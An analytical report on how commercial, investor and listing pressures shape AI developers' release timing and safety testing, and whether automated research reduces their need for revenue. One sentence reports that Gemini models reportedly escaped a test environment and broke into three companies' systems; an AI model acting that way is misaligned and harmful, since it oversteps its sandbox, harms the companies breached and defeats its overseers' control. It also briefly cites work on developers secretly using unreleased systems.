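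The timing of safety reports doesn't follow the same pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most commercial reason to hurry, published theirs on time, while Google, which could easily have delayed its release, published late. Google said that the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to businesses that may want such reports before they buy, so publishing on time could help sales. A report also doesn't show whether a company gave its staff enough time to do the tests it describes.

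Five of the six developers skipped or shelved a model, whatever their source of money. Most seem to have done so because the model was disappointing or a better one was nearly ready. The exception is OpenAI, which said GPT-6.1 Astra had not met its safety standards.

### Why Google can skip a model and still hurry

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Gemini 3.5 Pro would come out in June 2026. By late September, Google no longer planned to release it, according to The Business Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*. Meanwhile, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic launched Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Google began advertising its low prices more than its models' abilities. It also reorganised its DeepMind lab, whose founder, Demis Hassabis, stepped aside.

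Google probably did not plan to be cautious. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* interprets the change as a decision to focus on the next generation. Still, few companies could have missed a promised flagship release, fallen behind two rivals for months and kept paying for research out of profits. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply when customers merely disliked some of its models.

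On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon but released it only to selected cybersecurity partners and gave no date for general release. Google said it would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). Thirteen days later, it made the model available to everyone (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

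The restricted start cost Google little commercially. It could publish Argon's benchmark scores straight away, and its own staff were already using the model to rewrite code and free up memory in its data centres, Engadget reported. Google also had a safety reason to wait, because its Gemini models had reportedly escaped a test environment and broken into three companies' systems. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary early-access process, which may explain some of the 13 days.

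Google can also win customers by charging less. Argon's introductory price was $2 per million input tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. A company that depends on AI sales can't keep prices that low for long unless its costs are low too.

Google is still vulnerable to a rival that takes its search users. Its search business brought in about $198 billion in 2024. If chatbots took 5% of that, Google would lose about $10 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's total revenue in 2025. Fear of such losses explains why Google, one of the world's most profitable companies, rushed to announce Bard.

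Investors share this fear. In May 2025 an Apple executive, Eddy Cue, told a court that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time, and he blamed AI. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7% that day. Google replied that its total searches were still growing. Its search revenue also kept rising, so the threat may have been smaller than investors thought, but managers may rush to respond to a threat before they know how large it is.

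Meta has less to fear from chatbots, because people don't use Instagram or WhatsApp mainly to find information. The company delayed a Muse model in 2026 over safety and security, and it never released Behemoth, the largest of the Llama 4 models it announced in April 2025. Meta still hurried to hire researchers after Llama 4 failed to impress, so it clearly cares about its position in AI.

Even Google and Meta no longer pay for everything out of profits. Yeni Şafak reported that both were seeking new funding for data centres in autumn 2026. Their lenders expect advertising to repay the debt, so the two companies are not in OpenAI's position. The debt would begin to add to the pressure to release quickly if they had to persuade lenders that AI itself would pay for the data centres.

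### OpenAI's two audiences

The best-documented cases of haste involve OpenAI. This fits the prediction, though it may also be because an unusual number of its former staff have spoken publicly. OpenAI reportedly hurried o1 to impress investors and chose GPT-4o's launch date to compete with Google. When it feared losing ChatGPT users in December 2025, it postponed advertising, even though ads would have brought in money sooner.

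OpenAI's plans leave it dependent on investors for years. It expects to spend around $750 billion on computing through 2030, according to Mint. Five years of revenue at October's annualised rate of $50 billion would cover a third of that. OpenAI could cut planned spending more easily than it could cancel signed contracts, but investors are paying for the growth that spending is supposed to bring.

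The main evidence against the prediction is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the middle of a funding round, though it had only just launched GPT-6 Astra.

### DeepSeek before and after outside investors

DeepSeek is the closest example of a developer without commercial pressure. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI research unit at his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). He owned nearly 90% of DeepSeek until June 2026, and he once said that money had never been the company's problem.

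DeepSeek did wait, perhaps because of this freedom. It released V3 in December 2024 and its next main generation, V4, only in April 2026, with smaller updates in between. The press had expected a successor to its R1 reasoning model by May 2025, but DeepSeek never released it. In June 2025, The Information reported that Liang was not satisfied with the new model's performance.

The delay may have had more to do with chips than with Liang's patience. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train the model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. American export controls kept DeepSeek from buying the best Nvidia chips, no matter how much money its backer had.

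A developer funded by a patron isn't necessarily careful. DeepSeek, for example, published R1 for anyone to download in January 2025 but didn't describe its safety tests in detail until that September, in a journal article. A company without investors or large customers also has fewer outsiders who can ask it to test for longer.

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026. It raised about $7.4 billion, including around $3 billion from Liang. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026) reports that most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes and barred them from selling for five years. The only exception was a state-backed AI fund, which invested directly and kept its votes. Liang told investors that research on artificial general intelligence came before short-term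 profit.

Some investors still pressed DeepSeek to find more ways of charging users, and the company enlarged the teams working on AI agents that could bring in revenue, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. DeepSeek may have wanted to build agents anyway, but the report shows that even investors without votes can make commercial demands, because the company may need their money again.

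DeepSeek did need more money within months. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that it raised another 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, in October, after increasing its target at least twice. *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (孔, 2026), an article in a Chinese business magazine, reports that DeepSeek hired a chief financial officer in September and plans to list in 2027. It adds that the company kept its valuation before the new money at about 500 billion yuan, although investors offered far more than it had first asked for. Liang seems to have chosen useful shareholders, such as battery and chip companies, over the highest price.

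DeepSeek's releases have become more frequent since it started raising money. V4 came out in the month the company began its first round, and V4.1 Flash came out in September, a month before the second. Two cases are weak evidence that fundraising influences release timing, but the pattern would be worth noting if it continued before the planned listing.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Economists have studied how listing on a stock exchange affects companies' research and investment, but not how it affects when they release products. Comparing listed companies with private ones can mislead, because companies often list at a particular stage of growth. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein instead compared American companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. He used swings in the Nasdaq index just after each filing,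 because a falling market leads some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to how inventive they are.

Companies that went public produced about as many patents as before, but the quality of those patents, measured by citations from later patents, fell by roughly 40% relative to companies that stayed private. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The listed companies partly compensated by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' inventions. The decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that managers with a secure position can better resist market pressure.

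In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was largest in industries where share prices react most strongly to news about profits. The economists concluded that managers probably give up good long-term investments to improve the next earnings report.

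If AI developers behave the same way, a listed one might favour frequent upgrades over research that takes years, and might be reluctant to delay a launch until the next quarter. But both studies cover mostly ordinary companies, many of them small. The private companies in the second study were also closely held, with owners who rarely needed outside investors. DeepSeek was similar before June 2026, but OpenAI already answers to outside investors while private. Listing therefore probably changes less for a company like OpenAI than these results imply.

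Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have been public long enough for a first look at their release pace after listing. They listed in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026. Each released a new model about two and a half weeks before its listing and another about seven weeks after that model. Before the listings, the gaps between their main models had mostly been eight to twelve weeks. The pace rose slightly at most, and one shorter gap for each company could easily be chance.

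The two listed companies feel rivals' launches more than most developers do. Their shares fell when Kimi K3 came out, and The Straits Times reported that they fell again in September when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. It added that the industry speaks of a "DeepSeek death zone", where companies that can beat neither DeepSeek's performance nor its prices struggle to survive. A developer under little pressure itself can thus put a lot of pressure on others. Both companies have also started the process of listing a second time, in mainland China, so they have more investors to impress.

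SpaceX is a weaker test of the pressure from public shareholders. It listed in June 2026, but its shareholders also own a rocket and satellite business, and Anthropic pays it rent for chips. A late Grok model would therefore hurt SpaceX less than a late GLM model would hurt Zhipu. xAI was slow to publish its safety report for Grok 4, but that was a year before the listing, so the listing can't have caused the delay.

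The table lists the strongest and weakest pressures on each group. The entries for SpaceX and for developers without a product are based on little evidence.

| Developers | Strongest pressure | Weakest pressure | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta | Losing users, and the advertising they bring | Paying for compute from AI sales | Google rushed to announce Bard but could drop Gemini 3.5 Pro |
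| OpenAI | Keeping investors' confidence | Recruiting | Accounts of o1's launch, and spending plans far above sales |
| Anthropic | Growth in sales | An immediate need for cash | Compute contracts due by 2030, and $117.6 billion raised in November |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Rivals' launches | Paying for compute from AI sales | Income from chips, rockets and satellites |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Rivals' launches | Lasting capture of users, who can easily switch between open models | Sharp falls in their shares after rivals' launches |
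| DeepSeek | Investors' requests for revenue, since June 2026 | Sales | Sixteen months between V3 and V4 |
| Developers with no product | Keeping well-known researchers | Sales | Billions raised before any launch |

### Whether Anthropic's structure protects it from investors

Anthropic has the most elaborate defences against shareholders. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the company sells. Four of them can decide how to use it, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

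Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It told investors that its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It warned them that this purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. These investors therefore had fair notice that a model might be late.

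Supporters of the structure can point out that nobody who buys Anthropic's shares on the market can vote its leaders out. Google and Amazon, its largest outside backers, hold shares without ordinary votes. Once most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover harder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quoted Dario Amodei as promising on the day of the listing, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Eleven days later, the company announced the delay in training its next model.

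Sceptics reply that the structure lets Anthropic's managers delay a release but doesn't require them to. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust can replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but that is a slow way to stop an imminent launch. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which he sees as a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

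The founders also have a financial interest in the share price. Each owns more than 200 million shares, Mint reported, so a $10 fall would cost each of them at least $2 billion on paper. This motive is weaker because they have pledged to give away 80% of their shares eventually and can't sell most of them for a year. They could also give up 98% of their shares and keep their votes.

A charitable subsidiary will own almost 5% of Anthropic, and the board can increase the subsidiary's stake each time the share price rises by 50%. Even a founder who cares only about the public good therefore has a reason to want a higher share price.

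Public benefit status offers little protection by itself. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a company for failing to balance profit against its public purpose, so someone harmed by a rushed release could not sue under that rule. OpenAI has had this status since October 2025, and xAI gave it up in 2024.

Founder control is common among AI developers too. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with theirs. Zuckerberg's record suggests that such control protects a founder from investor pressure only up to a point. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. He kept spending on it but laid off more than 20,000 people over the following months to cut costs. Google rushed to announce Bard even though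 its founders hold about half of Alphabet's votes.

Formal control can fail when staff and investors both oppose its use, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had full legal control, dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all employees, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Anthropic's trustees could face similar opposition if they removed directors over a launch that staff and founders wanted.

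Both views are partly right because they concern different threats. Anthropic's structure should protect its managers well from shareholders who want to punish them for a delay. But shareholders' votes played no known part in the hurried launches of ChatGPT, Bard, GPT-4o or o1. Executives chose those dates because they feared a rival or wanted to impress investors, and Anthropic's founders could do the same with 50.1% of the votes.

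## Whether automated research weakens the need for revenue

Anthropic's founders can outvote its shareholders, but they still have to pay for compute. As AI systems take over more of the research, a developer's best model becomes more useful inside the company, and selling access to it may matter less. Chips that are running the model for researchers can't serve customers at the same time, so the developer has to choose between the two uses.

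### What a unit of compute earns

If a developer sells computing time to customers, it can spend the money on more compute later. If it uses the time for research, it gets results sooner but has less to spend. Research is the better choice only if it is worth more than what the lost revenue would have bought.

Suppose a dollar's worth of compute brings in n dollars from customers after other selling costs, and extra compute later costs k times the developer's usual price. By selling the compute now, the developer can buy n/k dollars' worth later, measured at the usual price. If it would use all of that for research, doing research with the original compute today is better only if research today is worth more than n/k times as much as the same research later.

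Anthropic's accounts give a first estimate of n. The Indian Express (2026) reported that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. It took in about $1.82 for each dollar it spent on them.

That average is a poor guide to the choice because most of the $8.95 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The $2.38 billion spent on serving paying customers brought in about $6.85 per dollar, or roughly $5.50 after partner fees and marketing.

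Even $5.50 is an average, and the next sale may earn much more or less. A company that is turning customers away can sell extra capacity at the full price. A company that has to cut its prices to attract more use also earns less on its existing sales. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that demand for tokens rises by only slightly more than 1% when prices fall by 1%. If demand rose by 1.1%, each extra token sold through a price cut would add only about 9% of its price to revenue. These are short-run estimates, and customers may respond more over time.

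The table shows how much the answer depends on the next sale and the price of extra compute. The doubled price and the halved earnings are illustrative.

| What the next dollar's worth of serving earns | Price of extra compute later | Research today must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| $5.50, the average | Usual price | 5.5 times the same research later |
| $5.50, the average | Twice the usual price | 2.75 times |
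| $2.75, half the average | Twice the usual price | 1.4 times |
| $0.50, if prices have to fall | Usual price | 0.5 times |

Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, which makes the last row unlikely for now. But it cut its Opus prices in September, so it may not be able to sell unlimited amounts at the old price.

More productive research doesn't automatically give a developer a stronger reason to use its compute for research now instead of selling it. If AI assistants permanently double what researchers get out of a given amount of compute, research today and research next year both become twice as valuable, so the developer can still gain by selling compute now to buy more later. The reason to do research now grows stronger when early research becomes especially valuable, for example because a rival is close or because the results speed up all later research. It also grows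 stronger when the developer can't turn money into chips quickly.

### Models of the choice

Gan models one developer over the same takeoff period as in the model of racing labs. That period lasts 18 months at full speed. In this model, a regulator divides the developer's compute, with 50% going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers at full speed.

Research speed grows only with the square root of compute, so a developer that halves its research compute still works at about 71% of its former speed. Starting from full speed, moving one percentage point of compute out of research delays the end of the period by about three days. These diminishing returns limit how much compute a developer would want to take from its customers.

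Gan asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the baseline, customers should give it up if they could use the research chips as soon as the research was finished, because any delay would then postpone a big improvement in their service. But if research already takes more than about 64% of compute, slowing it down is the cheaper option in either case. Anthropic may be past that point, since at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. (That includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be lower.)

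Gan also infers that Anthropic values using compute for research above the revenue it could earn by selling that compute to customers. The company calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and reports more demand than it can meet, yet it keeps most of its compute for uses other than serving customers. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Anthropic needs revenue less, because research also produces the models it will sell next year.

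In both this model and Gan's model of racing labs, compute doubles every six months no matter how much a developer sells, so neither model can show what happens to a developer that gives up revenue.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of feedback. Better AI speeds up the research that improves AI, and it also earns money that buys more chips. The paper first examines whether the research feedback alone could keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff or compute.

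It could if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster (about 1)
- how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable (largely unknown)
- how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve (about 6.5)

The second number would have to be at least 0.15, which means each one-point gain on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, and one point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

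Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The economists think this is an overestimate, and even a fourfold gain is well short of the roughly tenfold gain that the threshold implies.

But the return could have risen recently even if it averaged 9%. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of those 16 points, the return over that stretch would have been about 15%, at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

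When the model includes sales, the research feedback and the economic feedback together have to exceed 1. On the 9% estimate, research supplies a little under 0.6, so the economic feedback would have to supply more than 0.4. The model does not yet include an estimate of the economic feedback. If these figures are roughly right, a developer that stopped selling would lose one of the things that speed up its own progress, unless investors replaced the money.

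In their model, AI can also get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at customers' work. This could happen because AI does best on tasks with quick, clear checks, such as making code run faster. The developer would then have a much better research tool but only a slightly better product, and would gain less by releasing it.

### How developers divide their compute

The table compares estimates of how much compute spending goes to uses other than serving customers. Most come from Epoch AI. Gan calculated the two minimum figures for Anthropic from its prospectus, and the figures for the Chinese developers follow from dollar amounts in Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*.

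| Developer | Period | Share of compute spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic | 2025 | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |
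| MiniMax | Around its 2026 listing | About 78% | Research and development |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Around its 2026 listing | About 95% | Research and development |

The large developers show no common trend. OpenAI's research share fell as its customer base grew, while the share of Anthropic's compute that served paying customers shrank. Zhipu's high research share probably reflects a lack of customers more than a preference for research.

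Anthropic gave customers a smaller share of its compute in 2026, but it did not neglect them. Its revenue in the first half was 14 times as high as a year earlier, and each dollar of compute spent serving customers brought in about four times as much revenue as in 2025.

The companies' accounts are not fully comparable. Epoch AI based its 2025 figure for Anthropic on press reports of the company's own projections. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to the developers' models. Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales and counts all the revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue and paid for none of the compute, so its spending understates the compute its customers used. A developer may also be unable to move chips at a cloud partner from serving customers to research.

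AI agents are using a fast-growing share of research compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't have started above 1%, so the increase is weak evidence of how large it is now. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling roughly every month. Epoch valued that use at the prices customers pay, so its figure is also a rough guide to the sales OpenAI gives up when it is short of chips.

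### Whether sales, cash or investors will pay for research

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, describes a fictional developer, OpenBrain, that cares less about releasing its best model. OpenBrain builds an AI agent that triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. The company says the agent is too dangerous to release, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, similarly warned that a company could automate its research with unreleased systems and pull far ahead while outsiders knew little about it.

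The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since proposed that developers reserve a minimum share of compute for customers, according to Gan. This rule would have an effect only if developers would otherwise give customers less.

Even OpenBrain releases a smaller version of a later agent once its rivals have launched strong models. A real developer might do the same, selling a cheap model while its own researchers use the best one. If so, automation would delay the release of the strongest models without ending the pressure to sell something. Longer deployment lags would also make it harder for rivals to hold back together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

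Others expect developers to need revenue for as long as compute limits research. AI agents can suggest and program more experiments than people can, but each experiment still needs chips. Cunningham and colleagues list this constraint among the strongest arguments against a self-sustaining acceleration, though attempts to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce compute have been inconclusive. Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* that Anthropic told investors it "may be unable to train models that remain competitive", or may serve customers poorly, if it divides its compute badly.

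Money can still buy more chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A developer with higher revenue could outbid other users for some of the rest.

The best reply is that Anthropic could manage without sales for a while, because its share sale brought its cash and short-term investments to about $250 billion before fees. Its existing commitments come to about $130 billion over 18 months, the length of the takeoff in Gan's model, if the bills due after September 2027 arrive evenly. Other costs at the third-quarter rate add about $46 billion, bringing the total to about $176 billion, which Anthropic could on paper pay without any revenue.

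But those commitments wouldn't keep Anthropic's compute growing as fast as it has been. Its compute spending is quadrupling each year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If that continued from the third-quarter level, 18 months of compute would cost about $235 billion. Other costs would bring the total to about $280 billion, more than Anthropic has. Cash can therefore replace sales for a developer that stops expanding or expects to finish very soon, but not for one that plans to keep growing for years.

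Investors could also replace customers as a developer's source of funding. Cunningham and colleagues write that AI companies' budgets are "largely financed by investor expectations rather than current revenue". That description fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, whose operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi. A developer that relied on investors would still have to show them progress, but not necessarily through a general release.

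So far, though, the largest sums have gone to companies with fast-growing sales, and OpenAI had a difficult funding round even after launching GPT-6 Astra. Investors might care less about sales if they believed a company was close to fully automating its research. They would then have to judge claims about internal systems that few outsiders can check, and a public release is one of the most convincing ways to support them.

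### What happened as automation increased in 2026

By several measures, AI did much more of the developers' research in 2026. Claude led 26% of certain research tasks for Anthropic's future models, up from less than 1%, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic estime que Claude pourrait bientôt s'auto-améliorer... en partie*. Anthropic dated the higher figure to August and the lower one to February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

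Other measures show smaller gains or are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but that doesn't mean research is eight times as fast. The company also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

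On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly kept releasing their best models, which is some evidence that automation had not yet weakened their need for revenue. OpenAI started selling GPT-6 Astra three days before it announced the research intern, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 that autumn. When the companies withheld a model, as with Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, they cited safety. Outsiders can't be sure that safety was the only reason, because a company that wanted a model mainly for its own research could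 say the same thing, as OpenBrain does.

Anthropic's prospectus doesn't suggest that the company expects automated research to reduce its need for money. Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to mean a future stage when agents can build and train models themselves, and thezvi reads this as its core business plan. In an amended filing, Anthropic said AI might soon roughly double the company's overall pace of progress, KultureGeek reports. It expects that large-scale automation of research could begin in 2027, but says it has no system that can repeatedly design, train and improve its own successors. Anthropic still describes releasing more capable models as essential to its revenue, according to The Indian Express.

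Anthropic's compute purchases in the third quarter are further evidence of this. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts, according to *Anthropic-IPO* (Walter, Kurschat and Stephan, 2026). Without those purchases, and with the same sales, it would have made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion instead of a loss. Anthropic evidently preferred paying high prices to serving fewer customers or doing less research. Outsiders don't know how it divided the extra compute between customers and research.

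The table shows how much revenue Anthropic earned for each dollar it spent on compute, including compute for research.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.10 |
| Third | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.70 |

Revenue rose by about $3.20 for each extra dollar of compute between the first and second quarters, but by only about $1.30 between the second and third. These figures don't measure the true return on serving one more customer, since some of the added compute went to research and new models affected sales. But if extra compute continues to bring in so little revenue, Anthropic will have a stronger reason to keep it for research, even if automation advances no further.

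### What would change first

Predictions of when research will be largely automated range from months to years. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its successor on its own by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in August 2025 were more doubtful. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) gave an 8% chance. METR's forecasters answered before most of the automation gains of 2026, while Clark and OpenAI have an interest in sounding confident.

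If developers began to favour research over sales, customers would probably notice tighter usage limits or higher prices before any change in the pace of releases. A developer that runs its chips as one shared pool can quickly move them from serving customers to research, but it launches a major model only every few weeks or months, so a change in pace would take longer to notice.

Limits and high prices can also result from strong demand. If demand were the cause, compute used for customers would keep growing, but it would shrink if the company were moving chips to research. A fall in customers' share of compute isn't enough to tell the two apart, because the share of Anthropic's compute spending that served paying customers fell from at most 38% in 2025 to at most 27% in early 2026 while sales rose sharply. Anthropic's quarterly accounts should help outsiders track how much it spends on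 serving customers, with a delay of a few months.

A longer deployment lag would be a later sign, especially if a company spent months selling smaller models while its staff used a much stronger one. This evidence would be more convincing if the company had finished its safety tests and had enough chips to serve customers.

Investors might also start paying for automated research instead of expected sales from the current business. They would probably be doing so if Anthropic's valuation rose far above its 2026 level of 21 or 22 times annualized revenue while its sales growth slowed and it showed its best systems only in private.
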